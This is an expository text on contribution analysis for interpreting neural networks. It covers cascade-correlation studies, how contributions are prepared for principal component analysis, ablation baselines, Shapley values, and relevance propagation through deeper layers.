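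Bullinaria's ratio and the effective number can give quite different impressions of the same pattern. On pattern 1, losing either H3 or H4 would put A on the wrong side of 0.5, because their contributions are 1.8 and 2.8 times the net input. These ratios are high because the bias of −4.0 cancels so much of the sum. The effective number of 2.3 might suggest instead that A could tolerate losing one unit, since it implies that at least two contribute substantially. It measures only how evenly the contributions are spread, while Bullinaria's ratio also reflects how close the net input is to zero.

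## How should the contributions be prepared when connections skip layers?

In the networks described so far, only one hidden layer and the biases feed the outputs. Many networks also have cross connections, which skip one or more layers. An input unit can then affect an output directly, and hidden units in several layers can feed the same output. Shultz and Elman adapted contribution analysis to such networks in 1994. Shultz and Oshima-Takane modified the method in the same year, and Shultz and colleagues modified it again in 1995. All three studies applied principal component analysis to products of activations and weights, but they prepared the products differently, which greatly affected the results.

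### Networks that grow as they learn

All three studies used cascade-correlation, a learning algorithm that builds the network during training. Fahlman and Lebiere (1991), in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, designed it to learn faster than back-propagation. Back-propagation changes all the hidden units at once, so each unit's weights adjust to an error that the other units keep altering. Cascade-correlation trains the hidden units one at a time:

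1. Start with no hidden units. Connect every input unit and a bias unit directly to every output unit, and train these weights until the error stops falling.
2. If the error is still too large, create a candidate hidden unit that receives connections from every input unit and every existing hidden unit. Adjust its incoming weights so that its activation varies with the remaining error as strongly as possible.
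3. Freeze the new unit's incoming weights, connect it to every output unit, and retrain all the weights to the outputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error is small enough.

In step 2, the algorithm maximises

$$S = \sum_k \left| \sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(E_{ik} - \bar E_k) \right|$$

where $a_i$ is the candidate's activation on pattern $i$, $E_{ik}$ is the remaining error at output $k$, and the bars mark averages over the patterns. Because of the absolute value, the candidate's activation may either rise or fall with the error. Training its outgoing weight in step 3 then gives the weight whichever sign reduces the error. Fahlman and Lebiere typically trained four to eight candidates side by side and installed the best one.

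Each new hidden unit normally forms its own layer and connects directly to the outputs, as do the inputs. A network with two inputs and 15 hidden units therefore has 17 units that feed the outputs, not counting the bias, and only one of them is in the last hidden layer.

When connections skip layers, the hidden activations alone can leave out most of the network's solution. For example, Shultz and Elman trained networks to compare the sum of two integers with a third integer. An output unit can add the first two and subtract the third using only its direct connections from the inputs, because every unit sums its weighted inputs. Shultz and Elman concluded that the hidden unit mainly separated equal sums from unequal ones, so anyone who studied only its activation would have missed the addition.

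In a cascade network, contributions include the direct connections from the inputs, but each contribution measures only what a unit sends directly to an output. The first hidden unit also feeds all the later ones, and any effect it has through them counts towards their contributions instead of its own. The same is true of any effect an input unit has through the hidden units.

### One flat table

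Shultz and Elman replaced Sanger's slices with a single flat table that has a row for each input pattern and a column for each weight on a connection to an output unit. For example, the table for a network with four inputs, eight hidden units and two outputs has 24 columns, plus two more if the analyst includes the biases.

They applied principal component analysis to the whole table. They chose how many components to keep with the scree test, which plots the variance of each component in descending order and discards those after the curve levels off. They then applied varimax rotation, which turns the remaining components so that each has large loadings on a few columns and small loadings on the others. Finally, they plotted the patterns' scores to see what each component distinguished.

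Shultz and Elman called Sanger's slicing "somewhat cumbersome". Shultz and colleagues later argued that the flat table gives more valid results because it describes the network as a whole, but they did not report analyzing the same network both ways. For a network with one output, the two methods are almost the same, because the flat table is Sanger's slice for that output with extra columns for the inputs. Two of their three main tasks had only one output, so their results provide little evidence about which layout is better.

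We can learn more from the studies about two other choices: whether to include target signs and whether to base the principal components on correlations or covariances.

| Study | Target signs | Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Shultz and Elman | Yes | Correlation |
| Shultz and Oshima-Takane | No | Correlation |
| Shultz and colleagues | No | Covariance |

### Correlation or covariance?

With the covariance matrix, columns that vary more have more influence on the components. The correlation matrix removes this difference by standardising every column (subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation). Standardising makes sense when the columns are in different units, as height and income are. But contributions to an output are already on a common scale, and standardising them removes the weights from the analysis.

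To see why, take plain contributions, without target signs. The column for sending unit $j$ and output $k$ contains the values $a_{ij} w_{jk}$. Its average is $\bar a_j w_{jk}$ and its standard deviation is $\sigma_j |w_{jk}|$, where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the unit's activation. The standardised contribution is therefore

$$\frac{a_{ij} w_{jk} - \bar a_j w_{jk}}{\sigma_j |w_{jk}|} = \operatorname{sign}(w_{jk})\, \frac{a_{ij} - \bar a_j}{\sigma_j}$$

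Standardising a contribution cancels the size of the weight, leaving the standardised activation with its sign possibly reversed. Reversing a column's sign reverses its loadings but leaves the patterns' scores unchanged. If a network has several outputs, each unit's activation appears once for every output. So as long as no weight is zero, this analysis gives the same scores, up to a common scale factor, as an analysis of the standardised activations of the input and hidden units.

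Shultz and colleagues warned in 1995 that the correlation matrix leaves out variation in the weights. The sizes of the weights also cancel when the contributions include target signs, because a target sign changes only the sign of the activation. So neither of the 1994 studies used the sizes of the weights, even though Shultz and Elman had favoured contributions because they combine weights with activations.

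The invented network with hidden units H1 to H4 shows how misleading this can be. H2's contribution to output A varies by only 0.01 over the four patterns, while H3's varies by 1.60. The earlier analysis of A used the covariance matrix, so H3 dominated the first component and H2 hardly affected it. With the correlation matrix, the loadings on the first component are 0.49 for H1, −0.62 for H2 and 0.62 for H3. H2 now looks as important as H3, although its contribution to A hardly changes. (H4's contribution never varies, so it can't be standardised at all.)

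The covariance matrix does take account of the weights, but only in a limited way. The unrotated scores depend entirely on the dot products between the rows of the table, after subtracting the column averages. For patterns $i$ and $i'$, the dot product is

$$\sum_j \sum_k w_{jk}^2\, (a_{ij} - \bar a_j)(a_{i'j} - \bar a_j) = \sum_j \lVert w_j \rVert^2 (a_{ij} - \bar a_j)(a_{i'j} - \bar a_j)$$

Here $\lVert w_j \rVert$ is again the length of unit $j$'s vector of weights to the outputs. We would get the same scores by multiplying each unit's activation by this one number and analyzing the results.

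For example, H3's weights of 2.0 to A and −3.0 to B have a length of about 3.6. A unit with the same activations, a weight of 3.6 to A and no connection to B would have the same effect on the unrotated scores. A plot of these scores therefore can't show which outputs a component affects or in which direction, but the loadings do. Varimax rotation uses the loadings, so the rotated scores can also depend on how evenly a unit divides its weight among the outputs, though still not on the signs of the weights.

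### Continuous XOR

In the XOR task, the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. This gives only four patterns, so Shultz and Elman devised a continuous version with 100. In the version that Shultz and colleagues used, the inputs $x$ and $y$ each take ten values from 0.1 to 1.0. The target is +0.5 when exactly one input is above 0.55, and −0.5 otherwise. The three networks each added five or six hidden units and learned to classify every pattern correctly.

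Shultz and Elman had found two components using target signs and the correlation matrix. The scores formed four clusters of 25 patterns, one for each quadrant of the input space, but neither component had a clear role. When Shultz and Oshima-Takane dropped the target signs, the first two components represented $x$ and $y$, and the third separated positive from negative targets.

Using the covariance matrix instead, Shultz and colleagues found three components that accounted for 96.0% of the variance in one of the networks. The first accounted for 44.3% and separated positive from negative targets. The second and third accounted for 26.1% and 25.6%, and represented $x$ and $y$. Three of the six hidden units had large loadings on the first component.

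The last two analyses found the same three distinctions, but using the covariance matrix moved the one the network was trained to make from last place to first. Based on the derivation, this was probably because units with large weights to the output now had more influence on the components than units with small ones. The improvement was modest here, since an analyst could have worked out the network's solution from either set of components.

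### Arithmetic comparison

The preparation made more difference in a task that combined addition and multiplication. One input specified the operation, two gave integers from 0 to 9, and the fourth gave a number to compare with their sum or product. Two output units indicated whether the result was greater than, less than or equal to that number, with both units on for "equal". Shultz and colleagues trained three networks on 100 addition and 100 multiplication problems. Each network added seven or eight hidden units and very nearly mastered the problems.

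With the covariance matrix, four components accounted for 88.9% of the variance in one network:

| Component | Share of variance | What it distinguished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.1% | "Greater than" from "less than", with "equal" in between, at least for addition |
| 2 | 20.2% | Multiplication from addition |
| 3 | 10.6% | The first integer |
| 4 | 7.0% | The second integer |

The researchers checked the last two by looking at the problems with the most extreme scores. The first integer averaged 8.25 at one end of component 3 and 0.55 at the other. For component 4, the second integer averaged 2.00 at one end and 7.55 at the other.

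The earlier preparations gave much less orderly results. Using target signs and the correlation matrix, Shultz and Elman had found three components. None of them represented the integers, and they separated the answers and operations only in combination. For example, components 2 and 3 were both needed to separate multiplication from addition on problems with "less than" answers.

Without target signs, the largest components of the correlation matrix mostly represented the inputs, while smaller ones each contributed to separating answers and operations. No component isolated the "equal" problems. This fits the derivation, because the method was really analyzing activations, so an input unit had as much influence as any hidden unit, however small its weights to the outputs were.

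### Two spirals

In the two-spirals task, a network receives the $x$ and $y$ coordinates of a point and must classify the point as lying on one of two interlocking spirals. Each spiral has 97 points and winds three times around the origin. Fahlman and Lebiere chose the task as their main benchmark because it was extremely hard for networks trained by back-propagation. Cascade-correlation solved it in all 100 of their runs, with 12 to 19 hidden units.

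Shultz and Elman could not tell from their components how the networks separated the spirals. The patterns with the most extreme scores on a component formed an hourglass shape that covered about half of both spirals. Whenever a point on one spiral was in this shape, its mirror image on the other spiral was too.

Target signs explain this result. Every point $(x, y)$ on one spiral has a mirror image $(-x, -y)$ on the other. The activation of an input unit has opposite signs at these two points, and the activation of a hidden unit may also reverse. If a unit's contribution is $c$ at one point, it is then $-c$ at the other. The targets are also opposite, so multiplying by their signs gives

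$$(+1)(c) = c \qquad\text{and}\qquad (-1)(-c) = c$$

If every unit that feeds the output behaves this way, the two points have identical rows in the table, so no analysis of the table can separate them. Without target signs, the rows are exactly opposite, so the points have opposite scores on every component. Shultz and colleagues found this pattern when they used plain contributions.

But removing the target signs wasn't enough to make the components clear. Shultz and Oshima-Takane tried it with the correlation matrix and left the results out of their paper because they "were not very clear", according to a footnote in the 1995 study.

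The covariance matrix finally gave components that distinguished the spirals. In the network that Shultz and colleagues describe in detail, six components accounted for 97.9% of the variance. Components 2 and 4, which accounted for 20.7% and 9.8%, together separated most of one spiral from most of the other. A diagonal line across the plot of their scores put 11 points from each spiral on the wrong side, a total of 11.3% of all points. The network classified every point correctly, so other components must have distinguished the points that these two did not.

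The largest component, with 40.7% of the variance, represented the $x$ input, and component 6 represented $y$. The remaining two corresponded to particular regions of the spirals. The components that best separated the spirals therefore accounted for only about 30% of the variance.

Since the network has one output, Shultz and colleagues could have used the sum of each component's loadings to calculate its effect on that output, but they did not report this calculation. The sums for components 2 and 4 would have shown how much each affected the decision, and whether the diagonal line matched the way the network combined them.

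### The dispute over target signs

Shultz and colleagues object that a network has no targets while it computes its outputs. This is a good reason to leave target signs out of a description of how the network represents its inputs. Sanger, however, used the signs to measure how much a unit helps, and the objection doesn't apply to that use because how much a unit helps depends on the targets.

With a target sign, a bias unit's contribution is $+b_k$ or $-b_k$, depending on the target, so its column is a rescaled copy of the targets. Standardising the columns gives this copy as much influence as any other column, even if the bias is tiny.

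In networks that compared products, Shultz and Elman found that the first component separated "greater than" from "less than" answers. Contributions from the bias unit were among those associated with this component. Without target signs, the bias column is constant and has no effect on the components, so part of the separation must have come from the targets the researchers put into the table.

Shultz and Elman acknowledged that plain contributions have a disadvantage too, since they don't distinguish units that help from units that hinder. But an analyst can run principal component analysis on the plain contributions and afterwards multiply any of them by the sign of the target to see whether it pushed the output the right way.

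### How strong is the evidence?

Part of the argument against the correlation matrix is mathematical and doesn't depend on the experiments, because standardising cancels the size of the weights in any network. The claim that the covariance matrix reflects more accurately what a network has learned rests on small experiments. Shultz and colleagues trained three networks on each task, reported percentages for one and described the results for the other two as similar.

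They also decided what each component meant after seeing the results. They preferred the covariance matrix largely because its components matched task features they already knew about, such as the answer, the operation and the inputs. A network might solve a task using a less familiar combination of features, so a component that looked confusing could be more accurate than one that was easy to name. The averages for the most extreme scores support some of the names, but they show only what a component is correlated with.

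None of the three studies removed a unit to test its supposed role. Shultz and Elman suggested using the loadings to predict the effect of removing a unit, and Shultz and colleagues repeated the suggestion a year later. If a hidden unit has a large loading on a component, removing the unit should impair whatever the component does. For arithmetic comparison, a researcher could remove a unit with a large loading on component 2 and check whether the network began to confuse multiplication with addition.

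This test would be harder to interpret for continuous XOR. The components for $x$ and $y$ have no outputs of their own, so it isn't obvious what would count as impairing them. Removing an early hidden unit would also change the activations of all the later ones, and the loadings don't account for that change.

No later study appears to have directly tested whether a hidden unit's loadings predict the errors that follow its removal. Koene and Takane (1999) probably came closest in *Discriminant Component Pruning*, where they simplified back-propagation networks by pruning matrices of summed contributions between layers. They found that the pruned networks still performed well on new patterns, and argued that pruning made the networks easier to interpret. But this tests whether a network can do without certain components, which is a different question.

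Other work by the same group examined the outputs instead. Oshima-Takane, Takane and Takane (1998), in *Learning of First, Second, and Third Person Pronouns*, trained cascade-correlation networks to choose between "me", "you", "he" and "she" according to who was speaking, who was addressed and who was talked about. They plotted the networks' outputs for different speakers and addressees, and compared the plots with the correct rules. The researchers concluded from the plots that overheard speech was crucial for learning the correct rules. The plots showed which rules a network had learned, but not which hidden units were responsible.

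## Does a contribution tell what happens when the unit is removed?

Contribution analysis describes a network as it stands, while ablation changes the network and measures the result. For a hidden unit connected directly to an output, the two agree exactly at the net input. Setting hidden unit $j$'s activation to zero deletes one term from output $k$'s sum and leaves the others alone, so the new net input is

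$$z_{ik} - a_{ij}\, w_{jk} = z_{ik} - c_{ijk}$$

Removing a unit lowers the net input by exactly the unit's contribution. In the invented network, zeroing H3 on pattern 1 lowers A's net input by 1.80, from 0.98 to −0.82.

This also avoids the computation that worried Mozer and Smolensky, at least for units that feed only the outputs. One run through the patterns gives all the contributions, and the analyst then only has to subtract each one and apply the sigmoid again. This shortcut doesn't work for the early hidden units of a cascade-correlation network, because they also affect the later ones.

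### From the net input to the output

Because of the sigmoid, removing a unit can change the net input a lot but the output very little. If a unit contributes 2 to a net input of 8, removing it lowers the output from 0.9997 to 0.9975. If the net input is 1, removing the same contribution lowers the output from 0.73 to 0.27.

For the same reason, removing two units together can matter far more than removing either alone. Suppose an output has a bias of −2 and receives 4 from each of two hidden units, for a net input of 6. Removing one unit leaves a net input of 2 and lowers the output by only 0.12. Removing both leaves −2 and lowers the output by 0.88, almost four times the sum of the separate effects. An experimenter who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that neither mattered much. Their contributions of 4 each, next to a total of 6, show that the output can't survive losing both.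 (In deeper networks, later layers may also compensate for a removal.)

### Zero or the mean?

Ablation also requires choosing a baseline, the activation that replaces the real one. The next table gives A's output in the invented network after fixing H3 or H4 at zero or at its mean (0.50 for H3 and 0.90 for H4). A should be on for patterns 1 and 3.

| Pattern | Intact | H3 at zero | H3 at mean | H4 at zero | H4 at mean |
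|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

H4's activation is the same on every pattern, so fixing it at its mean changes nothing, but zeroing it turns A off on every pattern. Zeroing H3 also turns A off on every pattern, so error counts alone don't distinguish the two units. With H4 zeroed, A still responds more to patterns 1 and 3 than to the others, and a higher bias would restore the right answers. No change of bias can do this when H3 is zeroed, because A then gives almost the same output for patterns 1, 2 and 4.

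Fixing a unit at its mean lowers the net input by the centred contribution,

$$\tilde c_{ijk} = w_{jk}\,(a_{ij} - \bar a_j)$$

where $\bar a_j$ is the unit's mean activation over the patterns. Centred contributions have a sum of their own. The bias cancels, and they add up to the difference between the net input and its average:

$$z_{ik} - \bar z_k = \sum_j \tilde c_{ijk}$$

On pattern 1, the centred contributions to A are −0.075 from H1, −0.005 from H2, 0.80 from H3 and 0 from H4. They add up to 0.72, which is A's net input of 0.98 minus its average of 0.26. By mean absolute centred contribution, H3 now ranks first with 0.80, followed by H1 with 0.11, H2 with 0.005 and H4 with zero.

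Principal component analysis with the covariance matrix subtracts the column averages, so it already uses centred contributions. The standard deviation of a plain contribution also measures the typical size of the centred contribution.

H4's target-signed contributions to A also averaged zero, because A's target is 1 on exactly half the patterns. In that case, the average for unit $j$ and output $k$ is

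$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w_{jk}\,(\bar a_j^{\text{on}} - \bar a_j^{\text{off}})$$

where the two means are over the patterns with target 1 and target 0. Only the difference between them counts, so a constant activation cancels. With unequal classes it doesn't, but centring the contributions before applying the target signs gives H4 zero for any mixture of targets.

### Shifting an activation

The plain product also depends on where zero lies on a unit's activation scale. Suppose we add a constant $s$ to unit $j$'s activation on every pattern and subtract $s\,w_{jk}$ from the bias of each output $k$. The outputs stay the same, but the unit's plain contribution to each output $k$ changes by $s\,w_{jk}$. The centred contribution doesn't change, because the mean activation also shifts by $s$.

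For example, the designer of the invented network might have used hidden units that run from −0.5 to 0.5 instead of from 0 to 1. Subtracting 0.5 from every hidden activation and raising A's bias from −4.0 to 1.6 gives a network with identical outputs. On pattern 1, the contributions to A become:

| | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | Bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, scale from 0 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 2.70 | −4.00 | 0.98 |
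| Plain, scale from −0.5 to 0.5 | −2.70 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 0.98 |
| Centred, either scale | −0.075 | −0.005 | 0.80 | 0 | | 0.72 |

H1 was nearly inactive on the old scale, so its activation is near −0.5 on the new one. Multiplied by H1's large outgoing weight, this gives a mean absolute contribution of 2.63, now the largest of any hidden unit, although the network computes the same function as before.

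Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, describe the same problem for the inputs of a linear model, where multiplying an input by its coefficient implicitly compares the input with zero. In their example, a model makes a prediction from height, weight and gender. For the same man and the same model, gender gets a score of zero when men are coded as 0 and −10 when they are coded as 1. Comparing with the mean instead gives the same score under both codings.

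### The Shapley value of a sum

The example from Chen and colleagues uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among players. Each player's share is a weighted average of how much the total changes when that player joins each possible group of the other players. In a network, the players can be the hidden units, with an absent unit held at a baseline activation $r_j$.

If the total is an output's net input, adding unit $j$ changes it by $w_{jk}(a_{ij} - r_j)$ whichever group the unit joins, so there is no need to average over groups. A baseline of $r_j = 0$ gives the plain contribution, and setting $r_j$ to the unit's mean activation gives the centred one. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) states the mean-baseline result for linear models and credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with noting it earlier.

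That statement assumes that the inputs are independent, as does the proof in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), but hidden units rarely are. The assumption matters if we estimate an absent unit's activation from the units that are present. In the invented network, H2's activation is always 0.90 when H3's is 0.90, and 0.95 when H3's is 0.10, so each activation determines the other. If we divided only their joint centred contribution to A on pattern 1, each would receive about 0.40, even though H2's own centred contribution is −0.005. Chen and colleagues note that estimating absent features this way spreads credit among correlated features even when the model doesn't use them all. Ablation replaces one activation regardless of the others, so the formula holds without independence.

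The Shapley value of the output, after the sigmoid, has no such shortcut. In the earlier example with two contributions of 4, adding the first unit to a net input of −2 raises the output by 0.76, and adding the second raises it by another 0.12. Averaging over both orders gives each unit 0.44, and the two shares add up to the full change of 0.88. The number of groups of units to evaluate grows exponentially with the number of hidden units.

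### Evidence from larger networks

Units like H4 also occur in real models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a few very large, nearly constant activations in models that predict the next word of a text. These activations are entries in the list of numbers that a model passes from layer to layer for each word or piece of a word. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest averaged about 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141, while a typical activation was about 0.2.

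The researchers replaced only the massive activations, at most four per text, where they first appeared, and let the remaining layers run normally. Setting them to zero lowered average accuracy on five benchmark tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they were set to their mean values instead, accuracy was 68.94%, so the activations were acting as biases.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models. Their measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. These are some of the results on text from Wikipedia:

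| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,440.82 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |

Fixing the activations at their means was almost always harmless, while zeroing them ruined some models and barely affected others. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models zeroing would damage. These activations act through many later layers, so the experiments don't test the exact formula for the net input, but they do show that whether an activation looks indispensable or irrelevant can depend on the baseline value that replaces it.

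Fixing a unit at its mean activation doesn't always do less damage than setting it to zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that zeroing did significantly less damage in image networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) could not reproduce this in general, and found that the result depended on the activation function, the training method and the order in which units were removed. Zeroing was the better choice for networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches units off during training. This makes sense, since these networks have learned to work with units missing.

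A mean can also be a value that the unit never takes. H3's activation is always 0.90 or 0.10, so fixing it at 0.50 puts the network in a state that does not otherwise occur. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) therefore proposes the unit's most common activation as a baseline. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searches for the constant that reduces the model's performance least, and also tests resampling, which replaces the activation with the unit's activation on another input. For a unit connected directly to an output, each of these methods lowers the output's net input by $w_{jk}(a_{ij} - r_j)$, where the replacement value $r_j$ depends on the method. Resampling from the same patterns lowers it by the centred contribution on average.

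*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a model's components, and reruns its main experiments with means instead of zeros. For contribution analysis, the mean is the better baseline for studying how a network distinguishes its inputs, but zero is the right one for predicting the effects of actual damage, because a destroyed unit sends nothing and nobody adjusts the biases to compensate.

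### How much damage can a network survive?

Bullinaria and Chater (1995) used contributions to study when a network model of the brain is large enough to respond realistically to damage. They used the ratio of each contribution to the total net input, $C = c_{ijk} / z_{ik}$.

Removing a contribution leaves a net input of $(1 - C)\,z_{ik}$. If $C$ is above 1, the net input changes sign and the output crosses 0.5. If $C$ is between 0 and 1, the net input shrinks but keeps its sign. If $C$ is negative, the contribution had the opposite sign to the net input, so removing it moves the output further from 0.5. For H4 and output A on pattern 2, $C$ is 2.70 / −0.61, or about −4.4, so zeroing H4 pushes A further off.

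The same reasoning explains the lower cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.3 in Bullinaria's account of this work. If $N$ contributions each have a ratio above $1/N$, removing them together changes the sign, so a network with ratios above 0.5 is at risk if it loses two connections. Large ratios became rarer as the networks grew, and networks with more than about 150 hidden units had none above 1.

When one patient loses ability X but keeps Y, and another loses Y but keeps X, neuropsychologists often infer that the brain handles the two abilities in separate modules. Early simulations seemed to produce this pattern without modules. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, attributes those results largely to small networks, in which single units act as modules. When he and Chater made the networks larger, the pattern disappeared, and damage consistently affected irregular items more than regular ones.

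Bullinaria also compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units on a task that mixed regular and irregular items. Many contributions in the smaller network were much greater than the total, but very few in the larger network were. When every contribution is small and a random fraction $\alpha$ of them remains, the net input falls to about $\alpha z_{ik}$, as it would if all the weights were multiplied by $\alpha$.

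Suppose an output unit is correctly on only when its net input is at least 2.2, which gives an output of 0.9. A pattern with a net input of 10 stays correct until it loses about 78% of its contributions, but a pattern with a net input of 3 fails after losing about 27%. Frequent and regular items reach larger net inputs during training, so they can lose more contributions than other items before they fail.

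### Relevance as a weighted sum of contributions

To approximate relevance, the increase in error when a unit is removed, Mozer and Smolensky gave each unit $j$ an imaginary multiplier $\alpha_j$ on its activation. The unit works normally at $\alpha_j = 1$ and has no influence at $\alpha_j = 0$. If the error $E$ changed at a constant rate between these points, the relevance would equal the slope at 1 with its sign reversed:

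$$\rho_j = E_{\alpha_j = 0} - E_{\alpha_j = 1} \approx -\left.\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_j}\right|_{\alpha_j = 1}$$

For a unit wired directly to the outputs, the multiplier enters each net input through the term $\alpha_j\, a_{ij}\, w_{jk}$. The derivative of the net input with respect to $\alpha_j$ is therefore the contribution, and the chain rule gives

$$\hat\rho_j = -\sum_i \sum_k \frac{\partial E}{\partial z_{ik}}\; c_{ijk}$$

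The approximate relevance is a sum of contributions, each multiplied by the error's sensitivity to the net input it feeds into. Back-propagation already computes these sensitivities during training.

Mozer and Smolensky measured the error as the sum of the absolute differences between targets and outputs. For sigmoid outputs $o_{ik}$ with targets $t_{ik}$ of 0 and 1, the formula becomes

$$\hat\rho_j = \sum_i \sum_k (2t_{ik} - 1)\; o_{ik}(1 - o_{ik})\; c_{ijk}$$

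This is the sum of Sanger's target-signed contributions, weighted by the slope of the sigmoid. Contributions to a saturated output count for little.

With the usual squared error, each term has an extra factor of $2\,|t_{ik} - o_{ik}|$, which shrinks towards zero as the network learns a pattern. In one of Mozer and Smolensky's networks, for example, one hidden unit handled a rule that covered 15 cases and another handled a single exception. Absolute error gave the rule unit a relevance of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. Squared error gave them 0.029 and 0.033, wrongly ranking the exception unit first, because the network had learned the exception last and still had its largest error there.

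The approximation did well at choosing units to remove. In one task, a network had seven inputs but needed only two. Removing the least relevant inputs one at a time left two sufficient inputs in all 100 runs, while random removal would have succeeded in 9.5%. The estimates of how relevant each unit was were less accurate. In another task, the one input that mattered had a true relevance of 5.36 but an estimated relevance of 0.46, probably because the trained output was close to saturation.

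The estimate can also have the wrong sign. Counting only A's error in the invented network, zeroing H3 raises the total absolute error by 0.74, and the formula gives 0.57. Zeroing H4 raises it by 0.53, but the formula gives −0.24. Turning H4 down slightly does reduce the error, because A's sigmoid is steeper on patterns 2 and 4, where H4 does harm, than on patterns 1 and 3, where it helps. Turning it down all the way switches A off on patterns 1 and 3, which the slope at the starting point can't predict. (Averaging the slope along the whole path from the baseline would correct this.)

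The same formula with centred contributions estimates the effect of fixing a unit at its mean instead. The estimated increase in error is 0.66 for H3 and zero for H4, and the true increases are 0.74 and zero.

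## How can contributions be computed for units far from the output?

In a network with several hidden layers, most hidden units have no direct connection to an output, so there is no weight between the unit and the output to multiply by the unit's activation. These units affect the output through later units, which apply their own nonlinearities.

If the later layers were linear, a single weight could still describe a hidden unit's effect on the output. For example, if the unit had a weight of 3 to a later unit, which had a weight of 2 to the output, raising the first unit's activation by 1 would always raise the output's net input by 6. For a unit with several routes to the output, the analyst would multiply the weights along each route and add the products.

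If the later unit is a ReLU, however, the figure of 6 holds only while that unit is active. While it is inactive, small changes in the first unit have no effect. If the later unit is a sigmoid, the figure varies from almost 0 to 1.5, because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. The first unit's effect therefore depends on what the other units send to the later unit, which changes with the input pattern.

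### Activation times gradient

The simplest substitute for the missing weight is the gradient, the rate at which the output's net input changes with the unit's activation:

$$a_j\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a_j}$$

Multiplying a hidden unit's activation by the gradient of an output with respect to that activation gives the unit's contribution to that output. In the last hidden layer, the gradient is the outgoing weight $w_{jk}$, so this is the original product of activation and weight. One backward pass gives the gradients of one output with respect to every hidden unit. Mozer and Smolensky's approximate relevance is the same product, but with the error in place of the output and the sign reversed.

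A gradient describes only small changes, which causes trouble when a later unit is saturated. Take a network in which a hidden activation $h$ determines the output through

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - h)$$

The output rises with $h$ until $h$ reaches 1, then stays at 1. At $h = 2$ the gradient is zero, so activation times gradient is also zero. But setting $h$ to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

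The product of activation and gradient can also be too large. If $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h - 1)$ and $h = 1.1$, the output is 0.1, but the gradient is 1 and the product is 1.1. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) warn about this kind of overshoot in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, although their example puts the activation just below the threshold, where the gradient is actually zero.

### Passing shares backwards

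Another approach starts with the output and divides it among the units of the last hidden layer, then divides each of those scores among the units one layer further back, and so on. Landecker, Thomure and colleagues (2013), in *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks*, called their version contribution propagation. A unit in the top layer gets its activation times its weight in the final classifier. The score of any earlier unit $j$ is

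$$C_j = \sum_k s_{jk}\, C_k$$

where $k$ runs over the units that $j$ feeds, and $s_{jk}$ is the share of unit $k$'s activation that came from $j$. The shares for each unit $k$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

How a unit's contribution is divided among its inputs depends on the type of unit. Some units in Landecker and colleagues' network output their largest input, so that input gets the unit's whole contribution. Others respond most strongly when their inputs match a stored pattern, so the inputs closest to their stored values get the largest shares. An input that matches badly still gets a positive share, even though it lowers the unit's activation.

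Landecker and colleagues trained such a network to tell chairs from dalmatians, and it classified 94% of test images correctly on average. When they traced the scores back to the pixels, they judged by eye that 5 of 60 test images had been classified correctly mainly because of the background.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, uses contributions to set the shares. The output's relevance is its own value, and an earlier unit's relevance is

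$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k$$

The fraction is unit $j$'s contribution to unit $k$ divided by the sum of all contributions to unit $k$, so the relevances in each layer add up to the output. If the denominator includes the bias, then for the last hidden layer it equals the output's net input and cancels with the output's relevance, which leaves $a_j w_{jk}$.

Unlike Landecker and colleagues' shares, these shares can be negative or greater than 1, so they become very large when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a sigmoid unit with no bias receives contributions of 5.0 and −4.9 and has a weight of 1 to the output. Its net input is 0.1 and its activation is 0.525, so its relevance is 0.525. The two shares are 50 and −49, which gives the sending units relevances of 26.2 and −25.7. If the second contribution were −4.99, the relevances would be about 251 and −251.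 In both cases, activation times gradient gives each sending unit a value of about 1.25 in magnitude.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains the difference by showing that relevance propagation is equivalent to back-propagating gradients with each nonlinearity's slope replaced by its output divided by its input. For the sigmoid at 0.1, the slope is 0.25 but the ratio is 5.25, and the ratio grows without bound in magnitude as the input approaches zero. For an active ReLU, both are 1, so relevance propagation gives the same scores as activation times gradient in ReLU networks if the denominators include the biases, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows. Relevance propagation then also gives $h$ a score of zero in the saturation example.

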